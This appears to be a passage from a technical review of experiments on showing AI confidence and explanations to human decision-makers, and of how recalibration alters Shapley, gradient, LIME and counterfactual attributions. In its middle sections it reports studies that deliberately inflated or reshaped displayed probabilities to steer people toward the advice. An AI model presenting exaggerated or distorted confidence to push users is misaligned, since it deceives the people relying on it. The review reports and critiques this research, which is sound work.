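*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an early experiment on this question, which measured reliance and decision accuracy. The 72 participants, recruited online, guessed whether people in the 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status. Beside each fact was the number of people in ten with that characteristic who earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice cases, each participant worked through 40 more. In each of these, they gave their own answer, saw some information about the model, and then chose between their answer and the model's. A correct final answer earned 5 cents and a wrong one cost 2.

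Half of the participants saw the model's confidence, worded as "correct N times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". The researchers had checked that the model's probabilities matched the observed frequencies. The wording is still slightly too strong, because people who get the same probability may not be similar in any other way.

Each participant saw eight cases from each of five confidence bands between 50% and 100%. Selecting cases by confidence does not affect calibration. The model was right on 75% of the selected cases, about the accuracy expected of a calibrated model on this mix.

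Without the confidence figure, people used the model's answer about equally often at every confidence level. With it, they used the answer much more often when the model's confidence was above 80%, while between 50% and 80% there was little difference. The effect was similar when people had to decide whether to delegate a case without seeing the model's prediction. Strictly, this shows that reliance followed the stated confidence, and reliance became more appropriate only because that confidence was calibrated. If the model had been wrong on half of the predictions it made with 90% confidence, people would probably have followed it just as readily.

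However, seeing the confidence did not make people's final answers significantly more accurate. People working alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. People mostly agreed with the model already when its confidence was high. When its confidence was low, their own judgement was no better, because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them, as they are for the loan officer who is right on only 60% of the difficult cases.

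Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence would improve decisions more if people knew things that the model didn't. They tried to create this situation by giving half of the participants a model without access to marital status and telling them so. But that model was 83% accurate on test data, against 84% for the full model, so knowing marital status gave people little advantage.

A second experiment replaced the confidence with an explanation, a bar chart of Shapley values showing how much each fact had moved the prediction. Nine people saw the chart, and the researchers compared them with nine people from the first experiment who had seen only the prediction and nine who had also seen the confidence. Those who saw the chart used the model's answer about equally often at every confidence level, as did those who had seen only the prediction. The explanation also did not improve accuracy.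 With groups this small, the experiment could easily miss a moderate effect, so the result is weak evidence that explanations don't help.

Participants could have estimated the model's confidence from the chart by comparing the total lengths of the bars on each side. The researchers had hoped that people would become more cautious when no single fact stood out, but participants' behaviour showed no sign of this.

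A much larger study also found little benefit from explanations. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, gave 300 people either an income task like Zhang's or the task of predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. A third of them had no help, a third saw a model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a short if-then rule explaining it. On the income task, the prediction improved accuracy, but adding the rule didn't significantly improve it further. On the reoffending task, where the model was right only about 69% of the time, neither made a significant difference to accuracy. People followed the model more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but the rule didn't significantly improve this. Of the 200 people who saw the model's predictions, only 14 were more accurate than those predictions.

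Neither study tested whether people could predict what the model would do. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured people's behaviour, not their mental model of when the AI makes mistakes. They note that someone with a good mental model might not need to check the confidence each time. Their participants saw either a calibrated confidence or none, so the experiment can't show how much the calibration itself mattered.

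### Changing the calibration

Testing that requires giving different people different versions of the same model's probabilities, as Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) did in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* They trained one neural network to forecast rain in Australia and another to predict loan repayment, then recalibrated both with isotonic regression. This reduced the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, while accuracy stayed at about 80%.

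The rain experiment had 150 participants and the loan experiment had 175, each divided into five groups. In the rain experiment, people saw the chance of rain and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan experiment, they read about a borrower, rated how likely they were to approve the loan, and could revise the rating after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Everyone worked through 20 cases. After each one, they learned what had happened and rated their trust in the model.

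Recalibration made no significant difference to trust and had little effect on how closely people's decisions followed the predictions. Compared with the original probabilities, the correlation between decisions and predictions was slightly higher for rain and slightly lower for loans. With 30 or 35 people in each group, the experiments could have missed a small effect.

The participants also had little chance of noticing the improvement. Even if all 20 forecasts had given an 80% chance of rain, luck alone would typically have moved the observed frequency of rain by about nine percentage points, as much as the average error that recalibration removed. People who use a model for months might react differently.

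Nizri and colleagues then adjusted the calibrated probabilities using prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make decisions under risk. According to this theory, people treat very likely events as less likely than they are and very unlikely ones as more likely. A standard formula for the weight that people give to a probability p is

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

The researchers set γ to 0.71, an earlier survey's estimate for people in the United States. On this curve, a stated 90% has the effect of about 79%, and a stated 10% that of about 17%. The correction reverses the curve, so that people respond as if they had taken the original probability at face value. For people to give 80% its proper weight, the display has to show about 90%, and for 20% it has to show about 14%.

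People who saw the corrected probabilities made decisions that followed the predictions more closely. The correlation between decisions and predictions was significantly higher than in every other group, except for the group in the loan experiment that saw the same correction applied to the original, uncalibrated network. Trust ratings again did not differ significantly.

This correction makes the displayed number uncalibrated. When the screen shows a 90% chance of rain, it rains on only about 80% of those days. For such forecasts, the error is at least as large as the average error that isotonic regression had removed. Anyone who used that number to calculate something, such as the price of insuring an event against rain, would get the wrong answer.

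The experiment also doesn't show whether the correction led to better decisions, because Nizri and colleagues measured trust and the correlation between decisions and predictions. The correction spreads out the middle of the range, changing 20% to 14% and 80% to 90%, and larger differences may simply be easier to respond to consistently.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022), did measure decision accuracy, and it deliberately used overconfident advice. The four tasks were to identify the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in an online comment, and a person's income level. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, and it was roughly calibrated (ECE 0.074) before it was made overconfident. People marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the advice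 on the same scale, and could then move their marker.

In a first round, people adjusted their answers only about half of the time, even though the advice was usually better than their own judgement. On the paintings, for example, the advice was right 90% of the time, but people's accuracy rose only from 64% to 76%.

The researchers used this data to train a model of how people react to advice. They then looked for the change in stated confidence that would make people's final answers best. If z is the logit of the original advice, the new confidence in the recommended answer is

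σ(α|z| + β),

where α and β can't be negative. This has much the same form as Platt scaling, but the method chooses α and β for their effect on people's answers rather than to match how often the advice is right. The recommended answer itself never changes. A large β prevents the advice from ever looking unsure, and with β = 1, for instance, its stated confidence is at least 73%.

The researchers then recruited 50 new people for each task and gave each of them either the original or the overconfident advice. The overconfident advice improved accuracy and confidence in the right answer on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on the paintings and 1.7 on the cities.

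These gains make sense because the advice was right on 78 to 90% of the questions, depending on the task, while people on their own were right on 64 to 73%. Making the advice sound more certain pushed people towards it whether it was right or wrong, which helps when it is usually right. If the advice had been worse than people's own judgement, the same push would probably have made their decisions worse. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and say that it isn't ready for practical use. They didn't test experts, or people who use a system long enough to discover that its confidence is exaggerated.

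Both experiments show that people sometimes make better use of probabilities that are less well calibrated, but neither tested whether anyone understood the model better.

### Why calibrated advice can be hard to combine with one's own judgement

Even a perfectly rational person may be unable to make the best use of a calibrated probability. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) consider someone who forms an opinion before seeing the model's confidence. They assume that a rational person who would act at one level of confidence would also act if the model's confidence or their own were higher. They then prove that in some situations no decision rule of this kind is optimal, even though the model is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is informative.

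For example, suppose a doctor is deciding which of 1,000 patients to treat. For each patient, the doctor's own confidence that the treatment will help is either low or high, and the model gives a probability of either 0.4 or 0.6.

| Doctor's confidence | Model's probability | Patients | Treatment helps | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 0.4 | 350 | 70 | 0.2 |
| high | 0.4 | 350 | 210 | 0.6 |
| low | 0.6 | 200 | 140 | 0.7 |
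| high | 0.6 | 100 | 40 | 0.4 |

The model is calibrated, since the treatment helps 280 of the 700 patients to whom the model gives a probability of 0.4 and 180 of the 300 to whom it gives 0.6. The doctor's judgement is also informative, since the treatment helps 56% of patients when the doctor's confidence is high and 38% when it is low.

If all mistakes are equally bad, the doctor should treat a patient when the rate is above 0.5. This gives the right decision for 690 patients. But it requires a confident doctor to treat when the model gives 0.4 and not to treat when the model gives 0.6, which no sensible doctor would do. The best rule without such reversals treats everyone except the patients in the first row and is right for 670.

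The theorem shows that such situations exist, but not how common they are. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that they can arise even when the model gives the true probability given everything in its input, because the doctor may have noticed something that isn't in the input.

Their remedy is a property called human-alignment, which requires that the outcome never become less likely when neither the model's confidence nor the person's falls. Multicalibration can achieve this, with the groups defined by how confident the person is. In the example, the model would then give 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4 for the four rows, and a doctor who treated everyone above 0.5 would be right for all 690 patients. However, the doctor has to record an opinion before the model can give its probability.

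The researchers also looked at data from four tasks in which people had received advice from a classifier. People tended to make better decisions in the tasks where the model's confidence was better aligned with their own confidence. This evidence is suggestive at most, because there were only four tasks and they also differed in other ways.

An explanation might help in the last row of the table, where the doctor's judgment and the model's prediction both favour treatment but treatment helps only 40% of the patients. Unlike the probability of 0.6, an explanation could show that the model relied on the same misleading symptom as the doctor. The doctor would then have a reason not to count the prediction as independent support.

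### Confidence and explanations side by side

Many current systems show both a confidence and an explanation. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, a study of quiz tournaments, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed that people don't necessarily give the confidence much weight. In 24 games, 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI agents built on language models. On some questions, an agent could answer by itself unless its team had muted it. On others, the team first agreed on its own answer and then saw two agents' answers, each with a confidence and a short explanation.

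On this second kind of question, the teams' own answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in only 1.7% of the cases where that was possible, and missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct one. So both reliance and accuracy were good, but the confidence figures contributed little to either.

A researcher watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons teams gave when they revised an answer. Teams cited agreement between the agents for 54.8% of these decisions, explanations for 4.4% and confidence for 2.2%. When teams relied on confidence, they were right only 52.3% of the time.

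The agents' confidence figures weren't comparable. On a question whose answer was nitrogen, one agent said carbon with 93% confidence and another said nitrogen with 87%. To choose between two advisers by their confidence, a person needs both to be calibrated on the kinds of question where they disagree.

The teams did learn something about the agents by watching them play. They muted the agents more often on subjects where the agents were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning. When the two agents disagreed, the rate at which teams chose the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. Knowing where an agent tends to fail is part of understanding it, and the players seem to have learned this mainly from experience. However, Gor and colleagues didn't test whether players could predict an agent's answers. They also didn't vary the confidence or the explanations experimentally,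 so they can't isolate the effect of either.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with students, which had mixed results. In the first, 27 students solved visual puzzles in three stages. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence in their own answers rose only after they saw the explanation, although their accuracy did not rise at that stage.

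The second experiment, with 100 students, compared different kinds of help on similar puzzles. Showing the AI's probability for each possible answer, a written explanation, or a heat map was in each case no more effective than showing the AI's answer alone. Students who saw the probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 16.2% for those who read explanations, but the differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. These two groups both rated their understanding at just over 4 out of 5.

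In the third experiment, 80 students answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. Written explanations from a language model raised accuracy to 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for students who saw only the AI's answer and 47.0% for those who saw probabilities. The probabilities also got lower ratings for understanding, at 3.26 against 4.40.

The model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so these results don't show that calibrated probabilities are useless for this kind of question. The last two experiments also used questions chosen so that the AI would be right on six and wrong on four. Choosing questions this way breaks whatever calibration the AI had. A model that is normally right on 90% of its 90% predictions will look badly overconfident on a set with four mistakes in ten. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing cases according to the model's confidence.

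More experience with a system doesn't necessarily help people judge it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 British adults 15 images of skin lesions. Each image came with a melanoma score, a second score for how reliable the prediction was, and a heat map of the areas that had influenced it. Participants reported how much they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was likely to be. The researchers found no sign that these judgements came closer to the model's actual performance over the 15 cases.

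Before starting, some participants learned that blurring or rotating a picture could change the model's output. This warning affected their judgements of individual cases inconsistently, and less than the particular set of cases they saw. Participants rated their understanding of the system at about 5.6 out of 7 both before and after the task, but the study didn't test that understanding. Everyone saw the same display, so the study can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the heat map.

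Experts can also over-rely on a model that shows its uncertainty, according to a very small study by Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*. Five medical experts each looked at nine predictions about blood cells, with an uncertainty score for each prediction. Six of the predictions were wrong, and the experts agreed with these in 12 of 30 responses. The uncertainty score was low for three of the six wrong predictions. The score is not a probability, so it can't be calibrated in the usual sense.

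The experts then saw which parts of the image had caused the uncertainty. This tended to increase their confidence in correct predictions and reduce it in wrong ones with high uncertainty. The effect was mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty, and in four responses confidence in a wrong prediction went up. Those experts said the explanation matched their own doubts about the image. The study had five participants and no comparison group, so it can suggest ideas for a larger experiment but can't settle questions about reliance.

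### Testing understanding directly

*Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) is among the few studies to test understanding separately from reliance. In its experiments, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and 561 predicted whether the trees in an area of forest were mainly spruce or fir. Each person made 32 predictions and could revise each one after seeing a model's answer. The model's confidence was high in some cases and low in others. Some participants saw no explanation. The rest saw the importance of each feature, its contribution to the particular prediction, similar past cases, or a counterfactual.

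Participants then answered questions about the model that had right and wrong answers, and rated their own understanding. The researchers separately assessed whether people recognised when the model was uncertain and whether they trusted it too much or too little. The effects of the explanations differed greatly between the two tasks. Wang and Yin connect this with prior knowledge, since most people know more about crime than about forests. A method that helps people understand or use a model in a familiar subject may therefore fail in an unfamiliar one.

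Many studies rely on people's ratings of their own understanding. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) divided 196 people into two groups. One saw only accuracy figures for image classifiers, while the other also saw a map of where each classifier was uncertain. The questionnaire included the statement "Through the explanation, I know how the machine learner works". Someone who agrees with this feels informed, but may not be able to predict what the classifier would do.

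The table lists what each experiment varied and measured.

| Study | People | What varied | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 72, then 9 | whether people saw a confidence or an explanation | reliance, accuracy |
| Alufaisan and colleagues | 300 | whether people saw a prediction and an explanation | reliance, accuracy |
| Wang and Yin | 782 and 561 | type of explanation | understanding, recognition of uncertainty, reliance |
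| Vodrahalli and colleagues | 50 per task, plus a British repeat | calibration | accuracy, how often people changed their answer |
| Nizri and colleagues | 150 and 175 | calibration | trust, how closely decisions followed predictions |
| Cohen and colleagues | 27, 100 and 80 | type of help | self-rated understanding, reliance, accuracy |
| Ventura and colleagues | 418 | introduction to the system, set of cases | judgements of trust and accuracy |

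Only two of these studies varied calibration, and only Wang and Yin tested understanding with questions that had right and wrong answers. None did both, so these studies provide no direct evidence on whether calibrating a model's probabilities helps people understand it.

An experiment on this question could use an overconfident network and a copy recalibrated by temperature scaling. Both predict the same class for every case, so all participants would have the same behaviour to learn. Half would see the original confidence and half the recalibrated confidence, and some in each half would also see an attribution. The attributions would have to be identical for both versions, since otherwise the experiment would change the explanation along with the confidence.

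After a practice period, the researchers would hide the model's output and ask people to predict its answers, first for new cases and then for cases with one feature changed. For the skin clinic's models, they might ask what the model would answer if the ruler were removed from the photo. In a separate round, the researchers would show people the model's advice and measure how often they followed it when it was right and when it was wrong, and how accurate their final decisions were. Alufaisan and colleagues planned for 50 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The four groups here would need at least 200 people, and probably more to detect whether confidence and explanation work better together.

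Showing people the model's confidence, calibrated or not, might well help them predict what it will do, because they could see which features make it more or less certain. But calibrating that confidence would probably add little. Suppose the clinic's first model gave 0.95 to asymmetric lesions and 0.05 to the others, instead of 0.8 and 0.2. It would be overconfident, but its dependence on asymmetry would be just as easy to see. Recalibrating it would give people a more accurate idea of the risk of cancer, but no new evidence about how the model works.

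As an exception, recalibration could help people understand a model when its probabilities are rounded. An overconfident network might have logits of 5 and 8 for two cases, which correspond to probabilities of 99.3% and 99.97%. In the format that Zhang and colleagues used, both would appear as "10 times out of 10". Temperature scaling with T = 4 would change the probabilities to 78% and 88%, or 8 and 9 times out of 10, and people could then see that the model gave one case a higher probability. Showing them the logits would also reveal this difference.

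## Why does recalibrating a model change its explanations?

LIME and SHAP can give different attributions for the same prediction before and after temperature scaling, even though temperature scaling doesn't change the model's weights, logits or predicted classes. In *Calibrate to Interpret*, Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022) found such differences with all four of the image explanation methods they compared.

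Many methods explain a model's output probability, so their explanations can change when recalibration changes that probability. If the model computes the logit z, an explanation of the original model accounts for σ(z), and an explanation of the model recalibrated with temperature T accounts for σ(z/T). The computation that leads to z stays the same. A changed attribution therefore does not mean that the model now works differently, and both attributions can be faithful to the outputs they explain.

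Recalibration can also shrink some differences in probability while enlarging others. Raising the logit from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising it from 4 to 6 raises the probability only from 0.982 to 0.998. With T = 4, the first change becomes 0.50 to 0.56 and the second becomes 0.73 to 0.82, so the second is now larger. Features that change the logit where the model is already confident therefore gain credit relative to features that change it where the probability is near 0.5.

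### Shapley values on the logit scale

In a two-class model, the logit equals the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)), so many papers call this the log-odds scale. Let v(S) be the average logit when only the features in S are known. Temperature scaling divides every logit by T, so it also divides every average and every difference v(S with i) − v(S) in the Shapley formula by T. Each feature's Shapley value φᵢ therefore becomes φᵢ/T. This follows from linearity, one of the four axioms that together uniquely determine the Shapley value, as Cai (2025) explains in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*.

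If income contributes 2 to an applicant's logit and debt contributes −1, dividing the logit by a temperature of T = 4 changes the contributions to 0.5 and −0.25. Their signs, ranking and ratio stay the same. Platt scaling multiplies every contribution by its slope a, and its shift b cancels because each contribution is computed from differences between logits.

With more than two classes, some recalibration methods mix the logits. Matrix scaling, for example, replaces each class's logit with a weighted sum of all the old logits plus a constant. Because Shapley values are linear, the new values are the same weighted sum of the old ones, so an attribution for "melanoma" can now include part of the attribution for "mole". Matrix scaling can also change which class is predicted. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear method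 that never changes the predicted class.

### Shapley values on the probability scale

Suppose the bank explains one applicant's prediction using three features: income (1), savings (2) and years in the current job (3). It compares the applicant with a single reference applicant, whose values replace any feature that is hidden. When we subtract one Shapley value from another, every term that contains both income and savings, or neither, cancels:

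φ₁ − φ₂ = ½[(v₁ − v₂) + (v₁₃ − v₂₃)].

Here v₁₃ is the output when income and job come from the applicant and savings from the reference.

| Taken from the applicant | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| income | 1 | 0.731 | 0.562 |
| savings | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| income and job | 4 | 0.982 | 0.731 |
| savings and job | 6 | 0.998 | 0.818 |

On the probability scale, income leads savings by ½[0.231 − 0.016], or 0.108, at T = 1. At T = 4 the difference is ½[0.062 − 0.087], so savings lead by 0.012. The order switches at a T of about 2.8. On the logit scale, savings lead by 0.5/T at every temperature.

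The reversal depends on an interaction. Knowing the job adds 3 to the logit when income is known but 6 when savings are known. If each feature added a fixed amount to the logit, v₁₃ − v₂₃ would equal v₁ − v₂ on the logit scale, and the two differences would have the same sign after any increasing transformation of the logit. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) proves that, in that case, the Shapley ranking is the same for logits and probabilities.

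That proof covers comparison with a single reference case. SHAP usually averages over many cases, and then the two scales can disagree even without any interaction in the logit. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives an example in which the unknown features leave the logit at 0 or 4 with equal chance. The average logit is then 2, but the average probability is 0.741, which corresponds to a logit of only 1.05.

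Now suppose that learning one more feature fixes the logit at 2. The value on the logit scale doesn't change, so the feature gets no credit there for this step. On the probability scale it gets 0.140, because the probability rises from 0.741 to 0.881. At T = 4 the same step raises the probability from 0.616 to 0.622, and the credit falls to 0.007.

Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, measured how often log-odds and probability explanations disagree in a million simulated cases. Their logistic model had two independent features, whose contributions to the logit had standard deviations of 2 and 1. The two explanations disagreed about the sign of a feature's contribution in 6% of cases when the average logit was 0 and in 11% when it was 1. They disagreed about which feature was more important in 4% and 6% of cases, respectively. When the standard deviations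 were a hundred times smaller, the disagreement almost disappeared.

Dividing the logits by T also reduces their spread. For a large enough T, σ(z/T) is close to the straight line ½ + z/(4T), and if it were exactly straight, both scales would rank the features the same way. Temperature scaling an overconfident model therefore tends to bring its probability explanations closer to its logit explanations, as happened at the bank. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows that the two scales also disagree outside simulations, ordering the important features of a tree-based model differently for log-odds and for probability.

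A simpler attribution removes one feature at a time and records how far the probability drops. With two classes, temperature scaling can't change the order of these drops, because the removal that leaves the lowest probability before scaling also leaves the lowest after it. With more classes the order can change, because the recalibrated confidence depends on all the other classes' probabilities, as *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) shows. If removing one feature leaves probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and removing another leaves 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the top class drops equally in both cases, but at T = 2 its probability is 0.55 in the first case and 0.46 in the second.

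### Gradients

For two classes, p = σ(z/T), and the chain rule gives

∇p = [p(1 − p)/T] ∇z,

where ∇ stands for the list of slopes with respect to each input. The bracket is a single positive number, so temperature scaling multiplies every slope by the same amount. The gradient keeps its direction, and a saliency map scaled to its own brightest pixel looks the same at every T.

Recalibration does change the size of the gradient, which matters when comparing maps between cases. Suppose two cases have logits of 5 and 8, and the logit is equally sensitive to the inputs in both. At T = 1 the bracket is 0.0066 for the first and 0.00034 for the second, so the more confident prediction has a gradient about 20 times smaller. This flattening near probabilities of 0 and 1 is called saturation. At T = 4 the brackets are 0.043 and 0.026, so most of the difference is gone. Near a logit of 0, raising T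 from 1 to 4 instead shrinks the bracket, from 0.25 to 0.0625.

Changing the temperature T can change the direction of an integrated gradients explanation, even with two classes. This method averages gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. The gradient at each point is scaled by a different amount, and T determines how much weight goes to the parts of the path where the model is confident. If the logit responds to different features at different points, changing T shifts the averaged result between those features.

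With several classes, the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the logarithm of class c's probability is z_c/T − log Σ_k exp(z_k/T). Differentiating this and multiplying by p_c gives

∇p_c = (p_c/T)(∇z_c − Σ_k p_k ∇z_k).

The formula subtracts the average of the logits' gradients, weighted by the recalibrated probabilities. Since T changes these weights, it can change the direction of the result.

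Suppose a skin model gives melanoma a logit of 5, mole a logit of 3 and wart a logit of 1. Adding one unit of asymmetry lowers the mole logit by 1, adding one unit of darkness lowers the wart logit by 3, and neither change affects the melanoma logit.

| | T = 1 | T = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of melanoma | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Probability of mole | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Probability of wart | 0.02 | 0.19 |
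| Slope of melanoma's probability for asymmetry | 0.102 | 0.039 |
| Slope of melanoma's probability for darkness | 0.041 | 0.071 |

Asymmetry matters more than darkness before recalibration. Recalibration reverses this order because it makes a wart likely enough for darkness, which is evidence against a wart, to have a larger effect. The gradient of the melanoma logit alone is zero for both features at every temperature.

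Cai proves a corresponding result for Grad-CAM. Its heat map for a probability is a weighted sum of differences between the target class's logit map and the other classes' logit maps. In a photo of a cat and a boxer dog, the logit map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog, while the probability map did not. But when the target's probability is close to 1, all the weights are close to zero. For a picture of an axolotl that the network recognised with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, the logit map highlighted the animal but the probability map did not. To avoid this problem, Cai proposes explaining the sum of the class's logit and the logarithm of its probability.

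Temperature scaling would also restore some weight to the other classes, if the logits are still available. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods, notes that very confident probabilities can round to exactly 0 or 1 when a computer stores them, which erases the differences between their logits.

Grad-CAM normally starts from the logit, according to *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023). This may be why Scafarto and colleagues saw little change in Grad-CAM's maps in their early tests.

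### Isotonic regression

An isotonic curve has a gradient of zero on its flat steps and an undefined gradient at the jumps between them. A gradient method applied to the recalibrated probability will therefore return a map of zeros for almost every case, however strongly the original model responded to the inputs.

Perturbation methods have a similar difficulty. Suppose isotonic regression turns original probabilities from 0.70 up to 0.80 into 0.68, and those from 0.80 up to 0.87 into 0.83. An applicant has an original probability of 0.84. Replacing the applicant's income with the reference value lowers it to 0.81, and replacing the savings lowers it to 0.79. Before recalibration, the method attributes 0.03 to income and 0.05 to savings. Afterwards, it attributes nothing to income and 0.15 to savings. These new attributions depend on the boundary at 0.80 between the two ranges, which might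 move if the bank fitted the curve to another sample of loans.

*Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) contrasts this method with Platt scaling, which is strictly increasing and so never merges different scores. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, recommend strictly increasing recalibration for models that need explaining, and mention variants of isotonic regression that also keep scores distinct. They prove that such methods preserve all the information the output contains about the outcome. This guarantee doesn't cover the attributions, since temperature scaling satisfies it and still reversed the order of income and savings.

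Avoiding isotonic regression altogether can leave a model poorly calibrated. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that predict which customers will leave a phone company, argues that isotonic regression can correct the distorted probabilities of tree-based models trained with extra weight on the rarer class, but a single temperature can't. A practical compromise is to publish the isotonic probability, explain the original logit, and state in the explanation that it applies to the logit.

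### LIME and counterfactuals

Decker and colleagues point out that LIME and Shapley values are linear summaries, in which each attribution is a fixed weighted sum of the model's outputs on altered copies of the input. Dividing every output by T would therefore divide every attribution by T. But LIME normally fits the probability, which temperature scaling changes nonlinearly.

In one example, a prediction has a logit of 6, to which feature A contributes 2 and feature B contributes 3. Copies of the input without A, without B and without both have logits of 4, 3 and 1. If LIME gives all four versions equal weight, its coefficients on the probability scale are 0.119 for A and 0.148 for B, a ratio of 1.25. After recalibration with a temperature of T = 4, they are 0.102 and 0.154, a ratio of 1.51, which is close to the ratio of 1.5 on the logit scale. LIME's linear model also fits the recalibrated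 probabilities better than the original ones, missing each by 0.008 instead of 0.051. The example assumes that one temperature suits the altered copies as well as the original input, which is often untrue.

A counterfactual explanation depends on the cut-off as well as the model's output. In the earlier example, the applicant has a 0.6 chance of repaying and the bank's cut-off is 0.7. If every extra £1,000 of income adds 0.1 to the logit, the applicant needs about £4,400 more income to be accepted. If the bank then applies temperature scaling with T = 2 and keeps its cut-off, the applicant's probability falls to 0.55 and the extra income needed rises to about £12,900. If the bank instead lowered the cut-off to 0.60, the value to which temperature scaling converts 0.7, it would accept the same people as before and the applicant would still need about £4,400 more.

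The higher figure is correct because the bank's decision rule has changed, and the counterfactual describes the new rule. A bank that wants at least a 70% chance of repayment, and finds that its old model overestimated that chance, has good reason to accept fewer people. With a cut-off of 0.5, temperature scaling would not have changed the counterfactual, because it leaves a logit of 0 at 0. Platt scaling can move even this boundary because it also shifts the logit. Under the isotonic steps above, any cut-off between 0.68 and 0.83 gives the same counterfactual, since the applicant always has to reach an original probability of 0.80.

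### Choosing and reporting the scale

The logit scale has the advantage that temperature scaling only changes its units, and it still shows differences where probabilities are saturated. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested this on language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of options. Delaunay planted rules in the models' instructions so that the right explanation was known. When either of two triggers was enough to produce an outcome, one alone could push the probability close to 1, so adding the other changed it little. Shapley estimates on the logit scale recovered the interaction in 89 to 100% of these cases, depending on the model, compared with 57 to 82% on the probability scale. The two scales performed about equally well when the rule required both triggers or the output wasn't saturated.

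With several classes, however, a single logit has no fixed meaning, because adding the same amount to all the logits leaves every probability unchanged. That amount can vary with the input, so Lerma and Lucas point out that two networks can give identical probabilities but very different logit gradients. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by altering a network so that all its logits depend strongly on one corner of its last pooling layer. The change badly distorted the logit heat maps but left the probabilities and their heat maps the same.

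Explaining the difference between two logits, such as melanoma minus mole, avoids this problem because the amount added to both logits cancels. Temperature scaling only divides the difference by T. The explanation then covers only why the model scores melanoma higher than mole, which is often what a doctor wants to know.

Lerma and Lucas generally prefer to explain the probability, partly because training adjusts the network according to its probabilities, but they make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM that suffer from saturation. Kumar and Chandran advise choosing the output according to its use, which seems the best approach because no scale is correct for every purpose. A bank estimating its losses should explain the probability of default, and a bank explaining a refusal should explain the yes-or-no decision. If the recalibration is strictly increasing and the bank adjusts its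 cut-off to match, every decision stays the same, and so do the Shapley values for the decision.

Anyone who publishes an attribution should therefore say whether it explains a logit, a difference between logits, a probability or a decision. For a probability, they should also say whether it is the original or the recalibrated one, and for a decision, they should give the cut-off. The term "log-odds" can be ambiguous on its own. In Sudjianto and Burakov's example, averaging the logits gave 2, while averaging the probabilities and converting the result to log-odds gave 1.05. Recalibration divides only the first figure by T. At T = 4, the first figure becomes 0.5, but the second becomes 0.47 rather than the 0.26 that dividing by 4 would give.

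Anyone explaining a prediction also needs to state which cases they compared it with. In a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, a late-payment record was the largest reason for one applicant's refusal when they compared the applicant with a broad group who had narrowly passed. When they used the same model but compared the same applicant with people who had passed despite similar payment histories, the largest reason was heavy use of credit.

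## Do explanations get better when the model is calibrated?

Only a few experiments have compared explanations of a model before and after calibration. They mostly found improvements, but these were large for only one method, Meaningful Perturbation, and small for gradient methods. The researchers also judged explanations by different criteria. Some tested whether an explanation picked out features that the model depends on, some measured how smooth or stable it was, and some checked whether the probability it implied matched observed frequencies.

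### Attention weights in a film recommender

*Model Explanations under Calibration* (Jain and Madhyastha, 2019), an early study, examines a network that predicts whether a user will interact with a film. The network's attention weights set how much each film in the user's history counts toward the prediction. A website could cite the film with the largest weight as a reason, such as "we recommend this film because you watched that one".

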